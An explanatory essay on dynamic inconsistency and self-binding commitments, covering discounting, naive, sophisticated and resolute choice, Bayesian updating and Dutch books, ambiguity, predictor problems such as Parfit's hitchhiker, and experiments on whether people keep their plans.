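# Dynamic inconsistency and whether agents can be bound by commitments that change with belief

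## What is dynamic inconsistency, and what does it mean to be bound?

Dynamic inconsistency occurs when a person, firm or government makes a plan and later prefers to depart from it, in circumstances the plan already provided for. For example, someone decides on Sunday to start saving on payday, but when payday comes they spend the money instead, even though they were paid exactly what they expected. Strotz (1955) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, and economists and philosophers have argued about its causes and remedies since then.

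The remedies are commitments, which are things a person does or resolves now to determine what they do later. A commitment binds if the later self acts on it even when that self would otherwise choose differently. Most familiar examples involve temptation, where the earlier self seems wiser. Cases are harder when the later self's beliefs have changed, because it may know something the earlier self did not.

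### A plan for Saturday

On Thursday, Maya is considering a walk in the hills on Saturday. Decision theorists use a number called utility to represent how much an outcome matters to someone. For Maya, a dry walk has a utility of 10, a wet one −4, and a day at home 0. The train ticket is nonrefundable and reduces her utility by 2. Her credence that Saturday will be dry, meaning the probability she assigns to it, is 0.7.

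A decision tree shows this as a series of forks. At the first, Maya buys the ticket or does not. At the second, the weather turns out dry or wet, and at the last, she walks or stays home. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* defines a plan as specifying what to choose at each later point for every possible outcome of the chance events. "Buy the ticket, walk if it is dry, stay home if it is wet" is a plan. A policy specifies what to do in every situation Maya might face, including those that would not arise if she followed her plan, such as a dry Saturday with no ticket.

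She compares plans by their expected utility, multiplying the utility of each outcome by her credence in it and adding the results. The flexible plan comes to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5. Walking whatever the weather comes to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−6) = 3.8, and never buying a ticket comes to 0. So she buys the ticket and keeps Saturday morning open.

Maya plans to go for a walk on Saturday if it is dry. If it rains and she stays at home, she has kept to her plan. If it is dry and she would rather stay in bed, she is dynamically inconsistent. Researchers usually call a change of preference inconsistent only if new information doesn't explain it. In *“Eyes open” self-control*, Ainslie defines impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is poorer by the person's usual standards, "in the absence of any new information about its value." That is a good test as long as one remembers that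 a plan can already allow for new information, as Maya's does for the weather.

### Tastes, beliefs and other people

Strotz was interested in tastes. His consumer has a fixed stock of goods to spread over a stretch of time, and gives each future pleasure a weight that depends on how far off it is. Seen from date τ, a consumption path C has the value

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the utility of what he consumes at time t and λ, the discount function, is the weight for distance. Weights that belong to calendar dates cause no trouble. If champagne is worth more to him on 26 September because that is his birthday, it is worth more on that day whether he is planning in June or in August. Weights that belong to distance move along with the planner. Every day that passes brings all the remaining dates nearer and gives them new weights, so the best plan seen from today may not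 be the rest of yesterday's best plan.

Strotz showed that a planner's best path of consumption is guaranteed to stay best over time only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. The best path spreads consumption so that a little more would add the same discounted utility at every date. Its shape depends on the proportional rate at which λ(t), the weight on utility at distance t from the present, falls from one moment to the next. For the path to stay best as the planner moves forward, that rate must be the same at every distance, so λ(t) = kᵗ. In 1957, such a planner gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance as he did in 1956, so he still prefers the plan he made then.

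People do not seem to discount that way. According to Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, the experimental evidence favours a hyperbolic curve, which is steep for the near future and flat for the far. A simple version divides the size of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Take a choice between 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 13:

| Judged on | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 |
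|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Day 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Day 10 | 50 | 25 |

The two discount curves cross on day 8. Before then the person plans to wait for the 100, and afterwards she wants the 50, although she has learned nothing new about either reward. Someone who discounts at a constant 20 per cent a day values the smaller and larger rewards at 5.4 and 5.5 at the start and at 50 and 51.2 on day 10, so the larger reward stays ahead by the same 2.4 per cent throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates such a reversal of preference with a worker who always intends to save for retirement but, as each chance to save comes close, prefers one more small indulgence first.

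Beliefs can shift too. The standard way to learn is by conditioning, which means replacing the credence P(A) with P(A given E) on receiving evidence E. Maya can plan ahead for anything she expects to learn in this way. But suppose that on Thursday she thinks a certain weather site is worthless. Her credence in a dry Saturday, given that the site predicts rain, is still 0.7, so she plans to keep her ticket even if it does. On Friday the site predicts rain and she finds that she believes it. Her credence in a dry day falls to 0.05, the ticket is now worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to her, and she wants to sell it to a colleague for 1. Her tastes have not changed, and it is not obvious whether she is being gullible on Friday or was wrong about the site on Thursday.

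Other people can create the conflict even when an agent's tastes are consistent and she updates her beliefs correctly. Suppose the trains are cancelled, and a neighbour who judges people well will leave Maya his car keys on Friday night if he expects her to return the car with a full tank. She wants the car, so she plans to fill the tank. By Saturday evening she has had her walk, she is moving to another city the next day, and filling the tank means paying for petrol that someone else will burn. She would rather not pay, even though she foresaw all of this on Friday. The neighbour is a predictor, a party that forecasts the agent's policy and acts on the forecast.

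The two main theories of how to rank acts also disagree about cases with predictors. Suppose Maya has to buy the petrol on Friday night, after the neighbour has decided but before she knows his answer. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, so it implies that she should keep her money, because buying petrol can't change a decision he has already made. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they would be evidence for, so it implies that she should buy the petrol if the car matters enough to her, because buying it is evidence that he predicted she would and left the keys. By Saturday evening she knows that she got the car, and neither theory gives her a reason to pay.

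### Four ways to be bound

The best-known commitment is physical. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their ruin, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding around the story. Verbeek (2007) reports in *Rational Self-Commitment* that Elster defines committing oneself as acting now to have fewer options later, where binding oneself is easier than doing the right thing unaided. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster (2000) lists the means: people remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or avoid learning that they exist.

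The rope can bind Ulysses without his later cooperation, as long as it lasts until the song ends and the crew are willing to disobey his most recent order. It holds him whatever his reason for wanting to be free, even if he has spotted a reef that nobody else can see.

A penalty leaves an option open but makes it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice describes a workplace scheme that will start moving part of a worker's pay into a retirement fund in a month. The scheme charges heavily for withdrawals and requires a month's notice from anyone who wants to leave. A promise to a friend can work the same way for someone who hates breaking promises. Strotz had his nine-month academic salary paid over twelve months and gave up the interest.

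A penalty binds the later self only if someone else can impose it and it exceeds what the later self would gain by departing from the plan. A large enough change in belief can raise that gain above the penalty. On day 10 in the table above, a fine of more than 25 keeps the person waiting for her 100. If she then learns that the payer is nearly bankrupt, and her credence in ever receiving the 100 drops to 0.2, waiting is worth only 5 to her, and the fine must exceed 45 to stop her from taking the 50.

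An agent may also rely on resolve alone. In Verbeek's example, Ulysses works in an office in Troy and walks home past a bar called the Sirens. He knows that when his friends call him over he will want to join them. He decides to go home, and does, without taking another street to avoid the bar. On Verbeek's account, the decision itself counts as a reason. Ulysses could still join his friends, but he may no longer rationally consider it. The philosopher Scott Shapiro had made the stronger claim that a genuine decision makes the alternative unavailable. Verbeek replies that deciding would then cure weakness of will, since nobody who had genuinely decided could backslide, and people plainly do.

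So resolve works only if the later self still gives weight to the earlier decision. On the account of planning that Verbeek takes from Michael Bratman, plans resist reconsideration unless new information turns up, which is a proper reason to think again. Ulysses's resolve may therefore get him past the bar, but it may fail if he hears on the way that Penelope is out for the evening. Most people would probably want resolve to work this way.

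A standing disposition is a settled trait or habit that produces an act without a fresh choice each time. Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing near-term satisfactions, and that parents and social pressure train them to act as if they discounted at a constant rate. He thought this training changes some people's tastes but changes only the behavior of others, whose old tastes still lead to occasional binges and extravagances.

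A disposition can also be short-lived. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and he is soon reeling about the room urging the robber to go ahead, so the threat no longer works. His disposition works because it bypasses his deliberation, and it needs to last until the robber has gone. If he still responded to reasons, the robber could try to argue him out of it. The drawback is that he couldn't respond sensibly to good news either.

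Given all these devices, Strotz thought the puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. His answer was that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they also give things up to keep their options open. He considered this "of overwhelming importance" for the details of what they do later.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A person who has no way to bind herself must still decide how to plan around a future change of mind. The economist Peter Hammond illustrated this problem with a choice about an addictive drug, and Lotito uses the case to compare three kinds of chooser. Suppose that today the person assigns a utility of 10 to taking the drug for a while and stopping before it does harm, 0 to never starting, and −30 to becoming an addict. It is certain, however, that once she has started she will prefer carrying on to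 stopping.

The naive chooser picks the best path on the tree without asking whether she will follow it. She starts, intending to stop, but when the time comes she prefers to continue and ends up at −30.

A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from her last decision. She sees that if she starts she will not stop, so she rules out "start, then stop" as infeasible. She then chooses between addiction and abstinence, and abstains, for a utility of 0. Strotz called this consistent planning.

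The resolute chooser starts and then stops, despite her craving, because that was the plan she adopted, and she gets the full 10. Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, held that this can be rational. Others doubt it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* raises the question of what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan.

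An agent can be dynamically consistent in the academic sense, which means that she keeps to her plans, and still have a use for a means of binding herself. Suppose that a clinic in the story will, for a fee, lock the drug away after the first week. The naive chooser declines because she expects to stop anyway, and the resolute chooser does not need it. The sophisticated chooser would pay any fee below 10, because the clinic lets her reach the best outcome. She is still dynamically consistent, since she makes only plans that she will follow, and Lotito says explicitly that she avoids violating dynamic consistency. Some writers on internet forums about decision theory call having a use for such binding "dynamic instability", and readers who know only the academic term can easily mistake this for a charge of inconsistency.

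Ainslie uses "dynamic inconsistency" as a synonym for preference reversal. Ulysses's preferences reverse at the mast, so he is inconsistent in Ainslie's sense but consistent in Lotito's. He is also unstable in the sense used on the forums, since he had to be tied up and humiliated to stay safe. The definition in terms of plans is more useful for questions about commitment because it allows for a person who foresees the reversal and deals with it.

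An agent who foresees her own inconsistency can still be worse off because of it. A sophisticated Maya knows that she won't fill the tank and expects her neighbour to know it too, so she plans to spend Saturday at home. She follows this plan exactly, though she would happily have left him a deposit for the petrol instead.

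## When does a change of belief upset a good plan?

Learning something new does not usually upset a good plan, because a good plan already includes a response to what the agent might learn. This is a theorem for agents who rank plans by expected utility and learn by conditioning. When learning does upset a good plan, one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, so the short proof is worth giving in full.

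Suppose the agent is about to learn exactly one of the propositions E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ. A plan names an act aᵢ for each of them. Let V(a | E) be the expected utility of act a, worked out with credences conditioned on E. Ex ante, meaning judged from the agent's beliefs before the evidence arrives, the plan is worth

P(E₁) · V(a₁ | E₁) + P(E₂) · V(a₂ | E₂) + … + P(Eₙ) · V(aₙ | Eₙ).

Each act appears in only one term, and the weights P(Eᵢ) are the same for every plan. Suppose that on learning E₁ the agent would rather do b than a₁, so V(b | E₁) is greater than V(a₁ | E₁). Replacing a₁ with b would then have raised the plan's value from the start by P(E₁) times the difference. If P(E₁) was positive, the original plan was not the best one. A plan that is best ex ante therefore stays best after any evidence to which the agent gave a positive credence.

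Take Maya again. Suppose that her train now leaves on Friday night, after the evening forecast, and that anyone who takes it will be walking on Saturday in any weather. Counting the ticket, a dry walk is worth 8 to her, a wet one −6, and staying at home 0. She trusts the forecast up to a point, and her credences on Thursday are these:

| | Forecast of sun | Forecast of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday dry | 0.6 | 0.1 |
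| Saturday wet | 0.1 | 0.2 |

After a forecast of sun, her credence in a dry Saturday is 0.6/0.7, or 6/7, and going is worth 6. After a forecast of rain it is 1/3, and going is worth −4/3. She has four plans to choose from:

| Plan | Value on Thursday |
|---|---|
| Go if sun, stay if rain | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 |
| Go either way | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4/3) = 3.8 |
| Stay either way | 0 |
| Stay if sun, go if rain | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−4/3) = −0.4 |

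If Maya had to decide on Thursday, she would go. On Friday the forecast is for rain and she stays at home. She has the same policy on both days, so she is not being inconsistent.

The forecast is worth 0.4 to her, the difference between 4.2 and 3.8. Free evidence can never lower the value of her best plan, because she could ignore it. So the theorem probably doesn't apply to an agent who would pay not to learn something.

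### Updating by some other rule

The theorem has a converse, which economists state using two conditions, dynamic consistency and consequentialism, both defined in Kovach (2021), *Conservative Updating*. Dynamic consistency in this technical sense means that if an agent prefers "f if A happens, otherwise g" to g outright, then on learning A she prefers f to g. Consequentialism means that once she has learned A, she is indifferent between any two acts with the same results wherever A is true, so their results where A is false no longer matter. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved that an expected-utility maximiser satisfies both conditions exactly when she updates by Bayes' rule (conditioning). Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, had already reached the conclusion in their title without assuming expected utility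 at the outset.

Kovach models people who move only part of the way from their old credence to the one conditioning would give. If Maya moves halfway after a forecast of rain, her credence in a dry Saturday is 0.52 instead of 0.33. Going now seems worth about 1.2 to her, so she takes the train she had planned to miss. By her own reckoning on Thursday, this habit removes all the value of the forecast. In Kovach's model, such reversals happen only when the news conflicts with what the person already favoured. After a forecast of sun, Maya would still go as planned.

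An agent who breaks the rule also exposes herself to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one and that together guarantee her a loss. This Dutch book is diachronic, meaning that the bookmaker offers the bets at different times. David Lewis's *Why conditionalize?* (2010) contains the classic argument. Lewis wrote it in 1972 as a course handout, and Paul Teller put it into print with his permission.

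The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which an agent has a credence of 1/5 in T and 1/2 in S given T. She is about to learn whether T is true, and she knows that if it is, her credence in S will be 0.6 instead of 0.5. A bookmaker first sells her, for $0.02, a bet that pays $0.10 if T is true. He also buys from her, for $0.50, a bet that pays $1 if S is true, and she refunds him if T is false. Both prices are fair by her present credences. If T is true, he then sells her a $1 bet on S for $0.60, which is fair by her new credence.

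| | T false | T and S true | T true, S false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on T | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Conditional bet on S | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Later bet on S | none | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Total | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

If T is true, she has bought back for $0.60 a bet that she sold for $0.50, so she loses $0.10 whether or not S is true. The small bet on T spreads that loss so that she loses the same amount whether or not T is true. The bookmaker needs to know her updating rule, but he doesn't need to know anything about S or T that she doesn't.

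An agent who conditions is safe from this. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, credits the proof to Brian Skyrms. Rescorla also reports that philosophers increasingly doubt what such theorems establish, since a sure loss is a practical defect and showing that the beliefs themselves are at fault takes further argument. That objection matters less here because plans are practical. A better objection is that a sophisticated agent would see the third bet coming and refuse the first two. She would keep her two cents, but on Monday she would still expect to overpay for bets on S after learning T, so someone who could stop her would be useful.

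The losses may also be small. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers a decision-maker who conditions nearly all the time but discards his whole model of the world when it fails a statistical test. In this setting, dynamic consistency is equivalent to the absence of Dutch books, and someone who rarely departs from Bayes' rule is vulnerable only to small ones. That risk seems reasonable to accept in order to be able to abandon a bad model.

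### When the odds are unknown

Conditioning requires a definite starting credence, and people often don't have one. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn of 120 balls to show what can go wrong. Forty balls are black, and the other 80 are red and yellow in unknown proportions. Their decision-maker thinks there could be anywhere from 30 to 50 red balls, and she judges each bet by the composition that is worst for it.

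Someone will draw a ball, tell her whether it is yellow and, if it is not, let her bet on black or red for a prize of 1. There are two versions of the game. In one, a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1 whatever she was going to bet. Her worst-case chances of winning are:

| | Betting on black | Betting on red |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, yellow pays nothing | 40/120 = 0.33 | 30/120 = 0.25 |
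| In advance, yellow pays 1 | 70/120 = 0.58 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| After "not yellow", either game | 40/90 = 0.44 | 30/70 = 0.43 |

In the first game she plans to bet on black. In the second she plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together make up exactly 80 balls, however they are split. People typically make these choices in the puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Then she hears that the ball is not yellow. She updates each composition by Bayes' rule, finds that black now looks slightly better, and drops her plan in the second game.

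A different updating rule doesn't solve the problem. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) discusses the main rival, which keeps only the compositions that made the evidence most likely. "Not yellow" is most likely if there are 50 red balls, so red now has a chance of 5/9 and she bets on it in both games, which follows the second plan but breaks the first. Her plans rank the bets differently in the two games, but the games are identical once yellow is ruled out. Any rule that depends only on what is still possible must therefore rank the bets the same way in both games and break at least one of the plans.

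The proof fails here because the value of her plan is no longer a sum with a separate term for each piece of evidence. The composition that is worst for the whole plan need not be the worst after the news. The statistician Leonard Savage ruled out such preferences with his sure-thing principle. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Republicans would win, and so concludes that he should buy it. The formal version, postulate P2, implies that changing the prize on yellow should never change the ranking of black and red. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that P2 is equivalent to a rule of case-by-case reasoning much like the businessman's.

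According to Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, an agent who is sensitive to ambiguity must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, keeps consequentialism and assumes a sophisticated agent, who foresees her own later choices. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue and green in any proportion. Green always pays 1, and if the ball drawn is not green, the agent may bet on amber or blue. She would like to commit to blue, which has a worst-case value of 2/3, but she foresees that she will switch to amber, which has a worst-case value of 1/3. She therefore takes a safe option with a worst-case value of 1/2, though she would pay up to 1/6 to bind herself to blue. Siniscalchi also explains why such an agent may turn down free information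 when turning it down limits her later options.

Hanany and Klibanoff instead keep the plan and give up consequentialism. Their agent applies Bayes' rule only to those compositions that leave her original choice looking best. In the game where she planned to bet on black, she ends up putting the chance of black between 1/2 and 4/7, and in the other game she puts it between 4/9 and 1/2. If she is also offered a hedge that pays 19/36 on either black or red, the two ranges no longer touch. This amounts to resolute choice carried out through belief, and Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge their debt to McClennen. The drawback of this way of being consistent is that two people who know the same facts about the urn must believe different things about it because they made different plans.

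The reversal can also happen when the odds are known. Siniscalchi gives an example based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which one ball is drawn from 100 numbered balls. Balls 12 to 100 pay a million dollars. If the ball is one of the first eleven, the player chooses between a million for certain and a gamble that pays five million on ten of those balls and nothing on the other. Before the draw, some people plan to take the certain million, because that guarantees them a million whichever ball is drawn. Once they learn that the ball is among the first eleven, they prefer the gamble. Their credences were precise throughout and they updated them correctly, but unlike an expected-utility maximiser, they do not weigh outcomes in proportion to probability.

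### Evidence with a probability of zero

Suppose Maya is certain on Thursday that it will not snow. What she plans to do in snow then has zero weight in the expected value of her plan. "Walk if it snows" and "stay at home if it snows" are therefore worth the same to her, and a best plan may contain either. If it does snow, she cannot update by conditioning, because that would require dividing by her credence in snow, which is zero. She can abandon her plan for snow without any loss in expected value, as judged on Thursday. Lewis's argument does not cover this case either, since it requires a positive credence in each thing the agent might learn.

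Some evidence with probability zero is ordinary. The temperature at noon must have some exact value, but on the standard theory nearly every exact value has probability zero. Rescorla handles such evidence with the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's more general account of conditional probability, and he proves that the resulting rule is the only one that avoids a sure loss in the cases it covers.

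Ordinary conditioning gives no answer when the agent's credences gave the evidence no chance. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, compare several rules that give an answer for every event. In one of the simplest, the agent has a backup set of credences, which she conditions on the evidence only when her main credences gave it no chance. In a model by Pietro Ortoleva, she reacts to unexpected news by rejecting her old credences and choosing new ones under which the news was likely. Dominiak and colleagues prove that this leads to the same behaviour as moving to the nearest credences that fit the evidence, by the agent's own measure of nearness. Because the measure is her own, the model is less useful for working out what she *ought* to think about the snow. Still, if Maya uses her backup credences on Thursday to fill in that part of her plan, she will agree with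 it on Saturday.

The gap matters most in games. A player may give zero probability to a hostile move because she expects her own policy to deter it. The loss she would suffer by carrying out the policy then doesn't affect the policy's ex ante value. Maya's plan can cover snow, which she has thought of, but not a possibility that has never occurred to her.

### Evidence that later disappears

The proof also assumes that the agent will not know less later. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, asks what an agent should believe when her evidence gets worse. He challenges the doctrine that a rational person proportions belief to the evidence she has at the time.

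Suppose that on Monday a woman starts building an exact copy of herself, including her apparent memories, and of her surroundings. By Saturday there are two people with the same experiences, and neither can tell from her present experience which one she is. On a common view of evidence, the woman should now be only 50 per cent confident that she is the original. She should therefore be just as unsure that she ever went to school, although she was certain of it on Monday and has learned nothing since that she didn't expect.

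This directly upsets her plans. On Monday she pays $0.90 for a bet that pays $1 if she once went to school, and she plans to keep it. On Saturday she sells it back for $0.60, which now looks like a good price to her, losing $0.30. Schwarz also objects that her beliefs have foreseeably moved away from the truth, and that anyone who reasons this way could manipulate her own opinions. For example, a woman frightened by a lump in her neck could arrange for a hundred copies of herself, all with harmless lumps, and then be confident that hers is harmless.

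One reply is that only genuine memories count as evidence, and the copy has none. Schwarz answers with a case in which a treasure is hidden in a red, green or blue chest. The subject sees inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If she finds the treasure, the experimenter erases that memory overnight and leaves her as she would have been had the chest been empty. By Wednesday she seems to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is. If only genuine memories count, she should be nearly sure of blue when the treasure is in the blue chest, because both memories are genuine. When it is in one of the others, she has one genuine memory of an empty chest, so her credence in blue should be 1/2. Her credence started at 1/3, so it rises wherever the treasure is, and a bookmaker can profit from that. Schwarz thinks she should stay at 1/3, because she knows her state on Wednesday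 won't reflect what she saw.

The problem can arise even when no evidence is lost. In another of Schwarz's cases, a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads decides who goes through a duplicating machine. On heads, 99 copies of a man called Pedro and one of you wake up in a hundred rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. When you wake up, you see that you are not Pedro. If you reason as though you could have been anyone in the hundred rooms, heads gets a weight of 0.99 × 0.01 and tails 0.01 × 0.99, so your credence in heads falls from 0.99 to 0.5. But you knew before you fell asleep that you would not wake up as Pedro, and Schwarz says your credence should stay at 0.99.

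Schwarz's opponents include defenders of time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for an agent at a time depends only on her state of mind at that time. They ask why she should defer to a credence merely because it used to be hers. Schwarz replies that conditioning is a rule for how a state of mind should develop, and does not require her to look up her old credences and adopt them. He asks us to imagine a creature stitched together from one-second slices of different people, each slice coherent by itself, and says that we would not recognise it as an agent. This seems right, but it shows only that *some* rules must connect one moment with the next. A time-slice theorist could accept that agency requires such rules and still deny that the agent should now defer to a particular old credence.

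Schwarz admits that most of his cases are far-fetched, but forgetting is an everyday one, and he is more lenient about it. An ideal agent would never forget, but for people with limited memories it can be rational to keep a conclusion and forget the reasons for it. A retained belief is often evidence that the person once had good grounds for it. The same is presumably true of plans. If Maya finds "don't sell the ticket" in her diary and can't remember why she wrote it, she has some reason not to sell it.

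### Evidence that depends on the plan

The proof gave each piece of evidence the same chance whatever the agent planned. That is wrong for a player whose policy deters a hostile move, and it can be wrong whenever someone is predicting the agent. The value of a policy π is then

P(E₁ | π) · V(π | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ | π) · V(π | Eₙ),

where V(π | E) is the expected utility of following π once E has happened. The policy now affects each term twice. An agent who waits for E and then picks the best act maximises V and ignores the first factor, because by then E has happened and its probability no longer seems to matter. When P(E) was the same for every plan, ignoring it did no harm.

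The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller. The driver can't enforce the bargain, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the traveller will pay, and she leaves behind anyone she expects to cheat her. Counting death in the desert as zero, the two policies compare as follows:

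| Policy | Chance of reaching the city | Value on reaching the city | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 | 999,000 | 989,010 |
| Don't pay | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The policy of paying is better by $979,010. But once the traveller is in the city, paying gains her nothing and costs her $1,000. If she planned to pay, she is now dynamically inconsistent, as Maya was over the petrol, even though her tastes haven't changed and she has updated correctly. With these stakes, the driver's accuracy only has to exceed about 50.03 per cent for paying to be the better policy.

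Neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives her a reason to pay at that point, just as neither gave Maya one on Saturday evening. If a traveller follows either theory and knows how she will decide, she can't honestly say in the desert that she will pay. The driver will probably leave her there, even though she would gladly bind herself to pay if she could.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the difference as a pair of formulas. A causal decision theorist who has observed o ranks each act d by

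E[U | do(D = d), O = o],

the expected utility of making the decision come out as d, given the observation. The alternative is to rank whole decision rules r by

E[U | do(rule = r)],

with no observation on the right-hand side. The second formula still includes the path from the traveller's rule to the driver's prediction, whereas in the first the observation has blocked it. MacDermott and colleagues call the refusal to condition on what one has observed "updatelessness", and theories that recommend it tell the traveller to pay.

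People's intuitions about this problem are not very consistent. *Functional Decision Theory* compares it with a game in which a predictor shows the player two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The payoffs match the hitchhiker's, yet many philosophers who would pay the driver would take both boxes. Gratitude may explain some of the difference, since the driver has saved the hitchhiker's life. An evidential decision theorist who knew she was about to play would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million would lead her to take both boxes, and the predictor would have foreseen it.

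Even the power to bind oneself can do harm when a predictor is involved. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a game with an empty open box and a closed box. A predictor has put $100 in the closed box if she foresaw that the player would take only that box. The player may also decide by tossing a coin, and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land. The player then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

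If a causal decision theorist makes these choices one at a time, she can take the closed box, bet on "right" and collect $125. If she has to settle both choices at once, that plan stops looking best once she expects to follow it, because she would then be confident that the $100 is there and would do better to take both boxes and bet on "wrong", for $175. That plan fails too, since the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty. Tossing the coin and betting on "wrong" is the only plan that still looks best to her once she expects to follow it, and it is worth $75 on average. Schwarz concludes that she should not bind her later choice even if she could.

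## Do people keep to their plans when they learn something new?

People often abandon a plan when they learn something the plan already accounted for. An expected-utility maximiser who updates by conditioning would have no reason to do so. Experimenters can test whether people meet this standard by asking for a plan, letting chance decide what happens, and then asking again. It is harder to determine why someone drops a plan. Her beliefs or tastes may have changed, or she may never have weighed risks the way expected-utility theory assumes. Few experimenters have tried to distinguish these explanations.

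### Gamblers who change their minds

Barkan and Busemeyer, in *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, gave people a compulsory gamble followed by an optional one. Before playing, each participant said whether she would take the second gamble after a win and after a loss. She then played the first gamble and chose again.

Winners tended to turn down a second gamble they had planned to take, and losers tended to take one they had planned to refuse. Each person had made one plan for winning and another for losing, so neither group had learned anything their plans left out. But actually losing, rather than imagining a loss, could affect the choice in two ways. It could change a person's credences, if she feels due a win after losing. Or it could change her reference point, the level from which she counts gains and losses, so that the second gamble looks like a chance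 to break even.

Barkan and Busemeyer tested both explanations, and the model with the moving reference point fitted the choices best. So the gamblers seem to have changed their choices mostly because their tastes changed. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that temptation changes people's judgement of what is best as well as their desires. These gamblers may be an example, though their judgement of the odds seems to have held fairly steady.

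Investors also depart from their plans when they invest their own money. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2021) used brokerage records and a series of experiments to compare people's initial plans for taking risks with what they did afterwards. People planned to carry on after gains and stop after losses, but they cut their gains early and chased their losses.

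Suppose a man plans to bet £1 on each of up to five fair coin tosses and to quit as soon as he loses. He has an even chance of losing £1 and one chance in 32 of winning £5, and he can't lose more than £1. If he quits as soon as he wins, he has an even chance of winning £1 and one chance in 32 of losing £5. Both strategies have an average gain of zero, but he chose to play because he liked the first, and he ends up following the second. Heimer and colleagues found that more people accepted a risk when they could commit to their initial strategy, so some of them presumably expected to abandon it otherwise.

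In the three experiments of *Gambling for redemption*, people were more likely to gamble after an unfortunate event than after a fortunate one, although the event should have made no difference to their choice. Being influenced by an irrelevant event is a different failing from dropping a plan. *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes the principle that people should follow their plans to the end from the principle that they should consider only future events and final results. Someone who always gambles after bad luck, and always plans to, breaks only the second principle.

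### Who plans around a change of mind?

Asking people for their plans may affect what they do. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, point out that a participant has no incentive to report a plan honestly unless she has to carry it out. But a plan she has to carry out is a binding commitment, so the experimenter can't see whether she would have kept to it by choice. Being asked may also give her the idea that she ought to have a plan.

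They therefore inferred people's plans from other behaviour, using a common pattern of preference. Many people prefer a certain £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. The chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so nobody who maximises expected utility can hold both preferences strictly.

Suppose a student with these preferences can leave at once with a lottery that gives her a 25 per cent chance of £31 and otherwise pays £1. If she stays, she has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £50. If she doesn't reach it, she gets nothing. Suppose also that, at the start, she most prefers to stay and then gamble. If she reaches the second choice, however, she will prefer the certain £30.

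| Chooser | First choice | Second choice | Prospect at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stay | Take the £30 | 25% chance of £30 |
| Resolute | Stay | Gamble | 20% chance of £50 |
| Sophisticated | Leave | None | 25% chance of £31, otherwise £1 |

The naive student could have had £1 more, whether or not the 25 per cent chance came up, by leaving at once.

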